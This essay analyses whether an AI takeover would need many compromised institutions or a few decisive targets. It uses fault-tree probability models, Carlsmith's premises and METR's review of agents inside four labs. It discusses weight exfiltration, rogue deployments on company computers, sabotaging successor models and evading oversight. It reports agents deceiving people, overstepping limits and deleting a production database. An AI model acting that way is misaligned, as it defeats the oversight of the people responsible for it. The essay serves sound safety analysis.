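# Whether AI takeover needs many compromised systems or a few decisive targets

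## What does the question ask, and what would count as a takeover?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems gain control over the most important decisions, against human wishes, and humans cannot take that control back. Such scenarios usually involve a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. People who take the possibility seriously picture it in two ways. In the first, the AI has to overcome many more or less separate obstacles, including governments, armies, banks, power companies and rival AI developers, and a failure against any of them gives people warning and time to respond. In the second, a single breach is enough. For example, the AI gains control of the computers of the company that built it, or of the system through which a state commands its weapons, and can use that control to complete the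 takeover.

The difference matters for defense. If the AI must breach many institutions, each well-protected one makes its task harder. But if one breach is enough, protecting ninety-nine institutions well may not prevent a takeover when the hundredth is vulnerable.

The systems at issue are mostly AI agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines an agent as a system that uses tools and acts on its surroundings in pursuit of goals, with little or no human oversight. Each agent runs on a model, which consists of weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so a copy of the weights on an outside computer is, for practical purposes, a second copy of the AI. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses the term "rogue deployment" for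 agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR assessed the agents then at work inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that they could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust, and it expected that robustness to grow within months. Most of the disagreement is about whether a rogue deployment could lead to a takeover.

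### Takeover, disaster and temporary loss of control

Policy documents mostly use the term "loss of control", which is broader than takeover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies it to AI systems that operate outside anyone's control when regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes cases where people passively cede control as well as cases where AI systems undermine it. Takeover excludes cases where people could regain control at great cost and cases where they willingly hand it over. A slow drift into dependence that nobody wanted is harder to classify.

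In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) sort loss-of-control outcomes by severity and persistence. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and placed the 12 that were concrete enough for an estimate of economic cost on both scales. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which means both stopping the AI from doing more damage and halting the process it has already set off. Interrupting the harm does not include repairing the damage already done.

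This gives three categories. "Deviation" covers events that cost less than about $1.4 billion and that people can easily stop, such as the coding agent that wiped a company's production database after being told explicitly to change nothing. (The figure is the threshold at which US homeland-security planners counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event, adjusted for inflation.) "Bounded" loss of control covers great damage that people can contain, perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here, including one in which an AI locks administrators out of critical systems, hospitals and ports barely function, and services recover slowly after people take the systems offline. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent. The remaining four scenarios fall here, and all end in human extinction.

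The two scales, severity and persistence, are more useful than the graph that Stix and colleagues drew with them. They had no separate measure of persistence, so they used the same dollar estimate for both axes. They judged this close enough for their 12 cases, but it may not be for a takeover. Suppose nobody dies and the factories keep running, but no human vote or order ever again decides anything important. The economic cost could be small and the persistence total, and a single dollar figure cannot show both. Stix and colleagues set human disempowerment outside their scope because it is so uncertain, but persistence is still the scale that matters here. A plague or war that an AI starts and people eventually end is a disaster of the highest severity but not a takeover, and the same is true of a seizure of power that collapses after a month.

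Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, also distinguishes incidents where regaining control is extremely costly from those where it is impossible. The impossible cases need not end in extinction; they might instead leave humanity marginalised indefinitely. He argues that defenders can make some of these cases recoverable. For instance, power plant shutdown mechanisms that only people can physically operate might turn an irreversible incident into an extremely costly one. Whether an act by an AI is a takeover or a very costly incident could therefore depend on how well prepared the world is.

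In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three kinds of human loss that tend to occur together. Domination means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over people, incapacitation means that people lose the capacity to build decent lives, and disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation. Takeover is closest to disenfranchisement, which could happen even if people remained well fed and comfortable.

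Bales also finds a gap in the simplest argument for worry. An AI that gains money, computing power or technology gains what philosophers call "power to", the capacity to get things done. One party can gain this kind of power without another losing it. For example, a researcher who cures a disease gets rich and leaves everyone else more capable too. Only "power over" others requires someone else to lose power. An AI might well use the first kind to get the second, in order to direct human labour or to stop people from switching it off, but that needs a further argument. If people could retaliate with AI systems of their own, trade might serve the AI better than force. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely strong AI empowerment, and that the case for expecting so much is speculative. The same gap applies to any proposed single target. Showing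 that an AI could capture a company's data centres would show that it could gain a great deal of power to do things, but not that humans would then lose the deciding say.

### Decisive and major strategic advantage

A position from which that last step is assured is usually called a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Superintelligence* (2014) for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to give an AI complete domination of the world. Takeover is the result of using that advantage.

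The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, sensibly points out that how large a lead an actor needs depends on its surroundings, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might achieve little now. The entry adds that dominating the world may be far harder than destroying it, because a ruler has to withstand later attacks as well as present ones. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* tries to make the idea testable. By its definition, an actor has the advantage if it can, alone, stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own while it continues to advance, and if it would plausibly be willing to do so.

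The early Cold War shows why both conditions matter. For some years only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them, and several senior officers favoured a preventive war. President Eisenhower was unwilling to accept the death toll, and the Soviet Union built its own bombers and missiles, so the United States lost its enormous military lead without having used it to rule the world. A misaligned AI might lack Eisenhower's scruples, but it would still have to keep its lead.

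An AI could do a good deal of harm without a decisive strategic advantage. In 2018, Kaj Sotala, a researcher then working with the Foundational Research Institute, proposed a lower threshold called a major strategic advantage. *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* defines this as enough of an advantage to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, where a catastrophe means serious damage on a global scale and ten million or more deaths. An AI that devastated humanity and destroyed itself in the process would have had a major strategic advantage but not a decisive one.

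Sotala argues that competition could lead an AI to act before it could win outright. Suppose two AI systems could each achieve domination given enough time to prepare. The longer either waits, the more likely the other is to move first, so each has reason to act when its odds are best, even if they are poor. In one of his scenarios, many escaped AIs reason this way, and several do catastrophic damage before people contain them.

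The lower threshold complicates the evidence for single decisive targets. Sotala observes that whoever has authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war with no more than ordinary human intelligence. This is a very clear case of one point of control with vast consequences, but the advantage is only *major*, because starting the war would not by itself let that person, or an AI in the same position, govern what is left. Examples like this provide much of the support for the single-breach picture, but they establish less than they seem to. They still matter to takeover because a catastrophe can weaken institutions and make coordination harder, and Sotala suggests that another out-of-control AI might then do worse damage than it otherwise could.

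### How many routes, and how many targets on each

In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), Sotala argued that the risk is disjunctive, meaning that any one of several routes could give an AI a decisive advantage, so blocking one is not enough. He was replying to sceptics, who have long objected that a takeover requires a whole series of unlikely events, including the AI escaping and growing powerful unnoticed. Three of the four routes he listed are sudden: new software might exploit a large stock of idle computing power, machines might design ever faster machines, or an AI might design ever more intelligent successors. The fourth is a gradual transfer of work and responsibility to AI.

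The opposite of disjunctive is conjunctive, "A and B and C". Joseph Carlsmith's model of AI risk, in which six conditions must all hold, and Nate Soares's, in which any of several would bring disaster, are the standard examples that the EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives. The same entry concedes that real disasters mix the two forms. A disaster D might occur if conditions C₁ and C₂ both hold, or if C₃ holds alone:

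D = (C₁ and C₂) or C₃

People often confuse the number of routes in the formula, where a route is a complete way to take over, with the number of things that must succeed on each route. This formula has two routes. The first requires two things to succeed, and the second requires one. Sotala's reply to the sceptics concerns the number of routes and doesn't settle how many separate systems an AI would have to capture along any of them.

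Imagine an invented country that an AI could seize by any of three routes. The financial route requires control of the central bank, the main payment network, the tax authority and the largest cloud provider. The military route requires the army command, the police, the intelligence service and the arms factories. The political route requires the cabinet, the legislature, the courts and the broadcasters. The risk is disjunctive, since closing off the financial route leaves the other two open. But the AI has to capture all four institutions on a route, so defenders can keep it out by holding one on each, or three out of twelve. If the army command alone were enough for a takeover, there would still be three routes, but the army command would be the only institution whose loss was decisive by itself, and security at the tax authority could not make up for losing it.

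Sotala's own scheme has this mixed form. He lists the sources of an AI's capability, such as an intelligence explosion or skill at cyberwarfare, and separately lists the ways it might become free to act: it escapes, its makers release it, or it stays officially confined while everyone follows its advice. A scenario needs an entry from each list, and any entry will do.

A list of pathways to takeover can be misread as a count of targets. Pimpale names several pathways to domination that might be "independently sufficient", including drone swarms, cyberweapons, industrial capture and a strike that disarms an opponent's nuclear forces. The disarming strike is one method, but it has to disable every missile that could be fired in return, on land and at sea, because a handful of survivors may be enough to deter it. A list of conditions can be misread in the same way. The *International AI Safety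 Report 2026* states that loss of control requires sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity and a deployment environment that gives the AI an opportunity. These conditions are not targets that an AI has to break into, so they don't show how many institutions it would have to defeat.

### Three cases

Separating the number of routes from the number of targets per route turns the choice between "many systems" and "a few decisive targets" into a choice among three cases.

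- Any one of many systems suffices. Thousands of organisations might each hold something that would give an AI lasting power, and the AI can pick the weakest. Defenders must then protect nearly all of them.
- One of a few known targets suffices. The leading AI companies and the military commands of the major powers are the usual candidates. Defenders can concentrate on a short list, but they have to be right about what is on it.
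- The AI needs many systems together. No single capture is enough, and defenders can afford to lose some systems so long as they keep others that the AI cannot do without.

People who speak of a single point of failure often confuse the case where a few known targets are decisive with the case where a breach of any one of many systems would be fatal. The two need very different protection. Having a few decisive targets is dangerous, but defenders can manage a list that short, which they could not do if any of ten thousand breaches would be fatal.

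The line between needing a few decisive targets and needing many systems is blurred because a target can be decisive in two ways. Capturing it might give the AI lasting power directly, or it might make the remaining steps easy. Another of Sotala's scenarios illustrates the second. Google starts to follow an AI's strategic advice, the company becomes too powerful for society to stop, and the AI quietly sabotages rival AI projects until Google dominates the world. The AI starts with one company but also has to get past competitors and governments. Whether overcoming them counts as taking further targets or as a consequence of taking the first depends on how much they could still have resisted.

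Gruetzemacher lists five things an advanced AI would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, robots, factories and electric power, though some of them alone might keep an AI going in one region. This list supports the view that a takeover needs many systems, because even an AI that gained control of everything through one breach would have to keep all five working. It might not have to capture each of them if the people who run them kept working out of fear or ignorance, or if the same AI model already ran them all.

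## How do the odds change with the number of targets needed?

Engineers use fault trees to work out which combinations of failures would cause an accident in an aircraft, spacecraft or nuclear reactor, and the method can be applied to AI takeover almost unchanged. A fault tree is a diagram that starts from the accident and works back to its possible causes. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) traces the method to American aerospace and missile programmes of the early 1960s.

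Two kinds of gate connect the events in the tree. The event above an "and" gate happens when all the events below it happen, and the event above an "or" gate happens when at least one does. In a fault tree for takeover, an "or" gate at the top joins the routes, and an "and" gate on each route joins the targets. The formula D = (C₁ and C₂) or C₃ is a small fault tree written on one line.

To solve a tree, engineers reduce it to its minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a group of events that together cause the outcome, but would not if any one were removed. The formula has two, {C₁, C₂} and {C₃}. The pair {C₁, C₃} would also cause the outcome, but it isn't minimal, because C₃ is enough alone. A decisive target is a minimal cut set with a single member.

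An AI could seize the invented country by a financial, military or political route, each with four institutions. Suppose the AI has a 20% chance of capturing each institution, independently of the others.

- Chance of completing one particular route: 0.2⁴ = 0.16%
- Chance of completing at least one of the three: 1 − (1 − 0.0016)³ = 0.48%
- The same chance if the army command alone is enough: 1 − 0.8 × (1 − 0.0016)² = 20.3%

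About 140 separate four-institution routes would together pose as much danger as the army command alone. At these odds, reducing the number of institutions one route requires helps the AI far more than adding another route.

A takeover that requires several targets can still be a serious danger if each one is easy to capture. If an AI needs four targets and has an 80% chance of capturing each, it has a 41% chance of capturing them all, about twice its chance if it needs only one target but has a 20% chance of capturing it. Similarly, Stamatelatos and colleagues report that, in engineers' experience, accidents that emerge from several likely and almost harmless events are often a worse threat than a single rare, catastrophic mishap.

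### Twenty systems

Routes can also overlap, because different combinations of the same systems might serve equally well. The simplest model of this kind has n similar systems, of which the AI needs any k. If it breaches each with probability p, its chance of breaching at least k is

P(at least k of n) = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to i = n

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i systems out of n, and the rest of the expression is the chance that exactly those i fall while the others hold. Adams writes in *Binomial Distribution And The “k-out-of-n” Case*, a note from NASA's Kennedy Space Center, that the formula assumes a fixed number of independent trials with the same probability each time, and that it does not address common-cause failure.

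Imagine 20 systems, each of which the AI has a 20% chance of breaching, independently of the rest. On average it breaches four.

- If any one is enough, the AI fails only when all 20 hold, so it wins with probability 1 − 0.8²⁰ = 98.8%.
- If it needs ten, its chance is 0.26%, or about 1 in 385.
- If it needs all 20, its chance is 0.2²⁰, about 1 in 95 trillion.
- If three of the 20 are decisive, any one of those three is enough and the other 17 are irrelevant, its chance is 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8%.

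The attacker and the quality of the defences are the same in all four cases, but the AI's chance of success falls from near certainty to almost zero as the number of systems it needs rises. The number of routes to success is a poor guide to the danger. If any one system is enough, the AI almost always succeeds, although there are only 20 minimal cut sets. It almost always fails when it needs ten systems, even though every possible set of ten is then a minimal cut set, which makes 184,756 of them.

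The 20% figure is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. An AI with a 50% chance of breaching each system would breach ten or more of them 58.8% of the time, and one with an 80% chance would do so 99.9% of the time. Needing to breach many systems is therefore good protection only against an AI whose individual attempts usually fail.

The 98.8% figure also depends on the AI being able to keep trying after a failure. If it attacks the systems one at a time and the first failure ends the campaign by alerting everyone, its chance of compromising the one system it needs drops to 20%, because it gets only one attempt. Its chance of compromising ten drops to about 1 in 10 million, because it has to succeed ten times in a row. People who fear that compromising any one of many systems would be enough are assuming, usually without saying so, that failed attempts go unnoticed or unpunished.

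### A flaw that all the systems share

Independence is the weakest assumption. TU Berlin's *System Reliability*, a set of teaching notes, warns that it is a modelling choice, not a physical law. Components on the same power supply tend to fail together, and formulas that assume independence then make a system look more reliable than it is. In a takeover, the equivalent of the shared power supply would be a weakness common to many institutions, such as their all using the same AI model.

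Suppose there is a 10% chance that a shared flaw exists which opens all 20 systems at once. If it doesn't exist, the AI has its 20% chance at each, as before. When the AI needs ten systems, its odds become

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.0026 = 10.2%

which is about 39 times as high as without the flaw.

Part of that increase comes from weaker security, since each system's overall risk has risen from 20% to 28%. To isolate the effect of correlation, the last column of the table lowers the independent risk to 11.1%, which keeps each system's overall risk at 20%.

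| What the AI needs | No shared flaw | 10% chance of a shared flaw | Shared flaw, each system's total risk kept at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of 20 | 98.8% | 99.0% | 91.5% |
| Any one of 3 decisive systems | 48.8% | 53.9% | 36.8% |
| At least 10 of 20 | 0.26% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| All 20 | 1 in 95 trillion | 10.0% | 10.0% |

Correlation between breaches helps an AI that needs many systems and hinders one that needs only one, because it makes breaching all of them more likely and breaching none of them more likely too. The first outcome helps an AI that needs ten systems, but an AI that needs one gains nothing from breaching the other nineteen. The warning from TU Berlin therefore applies to systems with backups. Where a single failure is fatal, assuming independence overstates the risk.

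Needing to compromise more systems makes takeover less likely only to the extent that the systems fail separately. If they can't share a flaw, needing all 20 systems instead of ten makes takeover hundreds of billions of times less likely. The same change only lowers the odds from 10.2% to 10.0% when a shared flaw is possible.

The shared cause can also be uncertainty about the AI, rather than a flaw in the systems. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the AI is far more capable than anyone expected and breaches each system with probability 80%. Otherwise, it breaches each with probability 13.3%. The average probability per system is still 20%, but the chance of breaching ten systems is again 10.0%.

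Correlation also means that each breach should raise an observer's estimate of the chance of the next. In the example with the 10% flaw, the first system falls with probability 28%. If every earlier system has fallen, the second falls with probability 49%, the third with 79% and the fourth with 95%, because each breach makes it more likely that the flaw is real. Someone who used 28% for every system would put the chance that all four fall at 0.6%, but it is 10.1%. The same mistake is at the centre of a long-running argument about how likely AI catastrophe is.

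### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known staged estimate is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith gave each of six premises about the period up to 2070 a rough probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands how power works (65%).
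2. There are strong incentives to build it (80%).
3. Aligned versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. The result is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces how good the future can be (95%).

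The product is 5.1%, which he rounded to 5%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. He had always considered the original figure uncertain. When he assigned the premises low and high probabilities, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also called such estimates lower bounds, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true.

Only the fifth of Carlsmith's premises is about whether a takeover would succeed. The first four, whose probabilities multiply to 13.5%, concern whether dangerous misaligned AI is built, deployed and does serious harm. The sixth is a judgement about how bad disempowerment would be. The fifth does not specify how many institutions have to fall, because Carlsmith counts the combined effect of all the misaligned systems and does not require one AI to do everything.

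His 40% is compatible with any assumption about how many targets the AI would need. In the 20-system model, with no shared flaw, the AI would have a 40% chance of takeover if any one system were enough and it breached each with probability 2.5%. It would have the same chance with three decisive systems at 16% each, with ten systems needed at 45% each, or with all 20 needed at 96% each. Outside reviewers commissioned by Open Philanthropy gave probabilities for this premise ranging from well under 1% to 95%. Some of that spread may come from different assumptions about what an AI would have to capture, but this can't be determined from the probabilities alone.

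### Does multiplying stages bias the answer?

Yudkowsky made the usual objection to such chains before Carlsmith's report, in *The multiple stage fallacy*, using a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver as his example. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to become the Republican presidential nominee, gave each a 50% chance, and multiplied them to get about 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. Giving each of the remaining two stages a 50% chance implied a 25% chance of nomination, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

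Yudkowsky identified three errors that tend to occur together when people estimate an outcome's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its stages. First, they don't properly assume that the earlier stages succeeded when they estimate each later one, and even those who try rarely adjust enough for a surprise they have only imagined. Second, they overlook other ways of reaching the outcome. Third, they prefer middling probabilities, so listing more stages lowers the estimate whatever the subject.

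In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute criticized Carlsmith's estimate on the grounds that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ. That is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two. Soares's own figures for a three-premise version of the argument were 85%, 95% and 95%, or 77% overall. When he then filled in all six premises, he got 69%. His beliefs hadn't changed and he was on guard against the bias, but using the longer list still lowered his estimate by eight percentage points.

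Despite this objection, multiplication is valid if every probability is properly conditional on the earlier stages, because the product is then exactly the chance that all the stages occur. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, defended the method on practical grounds. Yudkowsky had given two examples of its failure, one of them Kaufman's own estimate of whether people frozen after death will ever be revived, but two examples are too few to establish a track record. Businesses routinely predict how many visitors will become customers by estimating each step, and Kaufman says this works much better than guessing the total.

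Carlsmith replied to Soares that some claims really are conjunctive. The chance that a person will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them should be tiny, even allowing for warnings about long lists. In his view, forecasters have to divide a problem where it really divides, and a factor that drives several stages should be its own premise. He did concede that he was considering a higher probability for the takeover premise, because a world in which misaligned AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage may well be one in which it can take over. As with the shared flaw, early success is evidence about the odds of later success.

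Estimates can also be too high. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that a long list of alternatives, each slightly overestimated, makes almost anything look likely. For instance, if losing any one of 20 targets would be enough for a takeover and the true chance of losing each is 1%, the total risk is 18%. An analyst who estimates 5% for each target would put the total at 64%. This error is easy to make because few people have an intuitive sense of the difference between a 1% and a 5% chance that a particular ministry or company will fall.

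### What has to go right, and what has to go wrong

Besides wanting higher numbers, Soares thought Carlsmith should have also written out the conditions for survival as a series of requirements. His example used three conditions, which were at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent, safety-minded research culture (60%). If humanity needs all three, its chance of survival is 22.5%. He stressed that these were not his real figures. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Lifland similarly objects that listing steps toward catastrophe may lead readers to lower estimates of the risk than listing steps toward safety.

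Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without all three conditions. If any two were enough, and the conditions were independent, the same three probabilities would give a 67.5% chance of survival, three times the chance if all three were necessary.

In 2022 Soares set out the argument at greater length and put the chance of ruin above 90%. He argued that survival needs a workable plan for using advanced AI safely, a technical solution, and organisations competent enough to carry both through. Ruin is disjunctive on his account because survival needs all three, so missing any one is enough to cause ruin. He accepted that the conditions were correlated, mainly through humanity's general competence, which he thought was low.

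*AI doom is not only disjunctive*, a reply to Soares, argues that some of his conditions seem close to certain once the others hold, so a long list of them proves little. Ten conditions at 99% each still leave a 90% chance that all are met. It also argues that anyone can write any event as a conjunction or a disjunction, so the form of an argument doesn't show how likely the event is.

In the post's model, a catastrophe from any one project to build human-level AI requires four things: the AI has goals that give it reason to seize power (35%), its makers fail to align it (25%), it gets access to real-world resources (75%), and it is powerful enough to take over (80%). Multiplying these gives 5.25%. But many projects will follow, and a failure at any of them could be fatal, so the post's overall estimate is about 25%. Five or six projects would produce that figure if each carried the same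 independent risk. The post predicts many more projects than that, but with falling risks and highly correlated outcomes.

The "or" in this model joins AI projects, not the institutions that an AI would have to defeat. Only the 80% relates to the number of institutions, and it is a single figure that isn't based on a list of targets. Soares's conditions for survival aren't targets either. The word "disjunctive" causes the same confusion in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), which applies it to the case for AI quickly outperforming humans in science and mathematics because any of several advantages, such as speed, would be enough.

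Soares also expects that an AI with good enough reasoning would design technology that could kill everyone at once, so it would never have to defeat institutions one by one. Carlsmith agreed that advanced nanotechnology and biotechnology seemed uniquely frightening, especially combined with nearly unlimited hacking ability. Without them, he found it harder to tell a convincing story in which an AI wins by persuading people, succeeding economically, or seizing ordinary weapons and infrastructure.

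## Would control of an AI company's models and computers be enough?

A leading AI company is a more plausible decisive target than most institutions because it has the weights of its best models, enough computing power to run them in very large numbers, and the means to train their successors. Governments, banks and armies will then install those successors, so an AI that captured its own maker might only have to wait for an army to buy the next model, whereas one that captured a bank would still have to break into the army's systems.

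Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, writes on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the top few companies are within months of one another, and she calls ChatGPT and Claude fairly interchangeable. A lead of a few months matters little while progress is steady, but it could matter enormously once AI systems do most AI research and so speed up their own improvement. If the leading company reached that point three months before its nearest rival, and its research then ran ten times as fast, it would make 30 months of progress at the old rate before the rival caught up to that point. Cotra thinks ordinary institutions and every other AI might then be unable to defend against the leader's AI, so people would have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude".

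In that post, she is mostly concerned that a company's own leaders would use such an advantage. A misaligned AI in control of the company could inherit it, but only if the company's research kept running at full speed. For that to happen, people would have to either not notice what had happened or be unable to do anything about it.

### Copied weights, the company's computers and future models

"Control of an AI company" can mean that an AI has copied its weights to outside computers, gained the use of the company's own computers, or become able to shape the models the company trains next. Arguments that an AI company is a decisive target often rely on the advantages of all three, although an AI could easily achieve one without the others.

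An AI could survive being shut down by its company if its weights had been copied elsewhere. The company can't switch off a copy it can't locate, and whoever runs the copy can remove its safety training. But the weights don't come with the computers, electricity or money needed to run them, and the copy won't improve unless someone trains it further, while the company keeps building better models.

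A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the company starts with 1,000 times the copy's resources and doubles them every six months, while the copy doubles its own every month. The copy catches up after

log₂(1,000) ÷ (1 − 1/6) ≈ 12 months

An escaped copy whose resources double every month would take about 24 months to catch up with a company that starts a million times ahead. If the copy can only match the company's rate of growth, it never catches up. Doubling every month is a very generous assumption, so an escaped copy probably needs a powerful host or a long time in hiding.

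A state could be that host. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo said in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that it was "quite plausible" that China would steal the weights of a leading American model. Such a theft would give the AI the computers that an escaped copy lacks, but it would also put the AI under new human managers with their own reasons to watch it closely.

Companies have some simple defences against the copying of model weights. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* suggests that limits on how much data can leave a data centre might make the removal of weights easy to detect. According to *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video commentary by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, by May 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve access to the weights, and Google DeepMind planned a similar rule.

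An AI that runs secretly on the company's own computers doesn't have to move its weights. It immediately has powerful hardware, close to the developers' code and data. Redwood Research therefore thinks this kind of rogue deployment may be much harder to prevent than an escape. But it is easier to end, because the company knows where its data centres are and can shut them down or, in the worst case, destroy them.

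The amount of computing power matters a great deal. An AI might divert a little of the capacity it was given for an experiment, or it might use most of a data centre without its operators noticing anything wrong. Redwood Research considers the smaller diversion dangerous mainly because even a short period of unsupervised work could be enough for the AI to look for a way to keep working unsupervised for longer.

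Redwood Research claims more broadly that a catastrophe requires either a few wildly superhuman actions or many more ordinary ones, whereas starting a rogue deployment is easier. If that is right, a company's computers are decisive only in the weaker sense, because capturing them doesn't give the AI lasting power but does remove the supervision that would otherwise have many chances to catch the AI before it gained that power.

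Influence over future models could reach much further. Customers would install a corrupted successor in their own institutions, and it could remain there after the company had deleted the model that corrupted it. Redwood Research calls sabotaging successors the most compelling candidate it has heard for a catastrophe that takes only a few actions, but says it knows of no compelling case for such shortcuts in general.

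In most writing on this possibility, the one seizing power is a person rather than an AI. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* describes AI systems that seem to serve everyone but are secretly loyal to one person or a small group. They work throughout the economy, government and armed forces, and look for ways to advance that person's or group's interests. In a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, a company's chief executive considers giving all of its AI models secret loyalties of this kind. The main obstacle is the company's automated monitoring and security, but by then AI systems do most of the research and few people are left to notice anything suspicious. A misaligned AI in the same position could use the same process for its own ends.

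However, the AI would have to wait. The company must train, test and sell the new model, and customers must trust it with something important, all before anyone finds the fault. Some customers will buy from a competitor instead. The AI also faces its own version of the alignment problem. It must make a more capable system keep the goals it chose, through later training that it may not control, or it will have helped to create a rival.

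### What METR found inside four companies

The best evidence on whether an AI could capture its maker's computers comes from METR's May 2026 *Frontier Risk Report*, which concluded that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments. METR based this conclusion on the agents' motive, opportunity and means. Between 16 February and 16 March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning that the models write out as they work, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI.

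METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work, or to appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. 80,000 Hours explains that an agent might grab extra computing power because its training rewarded it for completing tasks, and more computing power helps. An agent with that motive has little reason to continue once the task is over, so rule-breaking during tasks is only weak evidence that agents would attempt a takeover.

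On opportunity, METR found that the companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. One of its researchers, David Rein, spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misaligned AI and found weaknesses, which the company began fixing. He still expected a real misaligned model to be caught within days, or at most weeks, because it would have to take many actions to achieve anything important. Most of the damage it had done by then could be found and reversed.

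The agents were limited mainly by a lack of resources and skill. According to 80,000 Hours, an agent at Anthropic could gain a foothold large enough to run about one copy of a leading model. METR concluded that agents could not hide a sizeable deployment from an active investigation, or keep one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. The agents were very good at work with quick, clear feedback, such as finding flaws in software, but much worse at strategy, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. When METR's researcher compiled 16 effective and 16 ineffective plans for defeating Anthropic's oversight, the company's best models did little better than chance at telling them apart.

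To survive an investigation, an agent would have to get a long series of steps right and leave many separate records that all fit the same innocent story. Its success would therefore be very sensitive to small errors. For example, if hiding took 50 independent steps and one mistake were fatal, the agent would have to get all 50 right.

- An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time stays hidden with probability 0.95⁵⁰ = 7.7%.
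- At 99% per step, its chance is 60.5%.
- At 99.9%, its chance is 95.1%.

The numbers are invented, but they show why METR could find that agents were bad at hiding and still expect rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. With an improvement in reliability that is hardly noticeable on a single task, a rogue deployment could go from almost certainly being discovered to probably succeeding.

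The study's conditions limit how much we can conclude from it. Any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its information, and companies could remove non-public details about themselves. METR also acknowledges leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions. However, the published report did not need the companies' approval, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements.

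METR tentatively planned a second round for late 2026. By early December it had not published another report on all four companies, and its follow-up work on companies' internal risks had concentrated on Anthropic. As part of that work, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was fairly light and based only on the company's internal risk report. METR had much better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers.

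Later publications suggest that the spring findings are quickly going out of date. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

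The July 2026 break-ins are another reason not to treat the spring assessment as current. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written that September, Cotra (2026) says researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to seize control. She thinks it is hard to put a confident upper limit on the risk even for the coming months, because nobody knows whether self-improving AI will suddenly become able to topple states.

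### What remains after a company has fallen

METR studied whether an AI could gain a foothold inside a company, which is a separate question from whether that foothold would lead to a takeover. If a single company were a decisive target in the full sense, an AI that captured it would have a close to 100% chance of taking over. Capturing a company would be evidence that the AI is unusually capable, so estimating this chance by judging how hard each remaining step looks for today's systems gives too low an answer.

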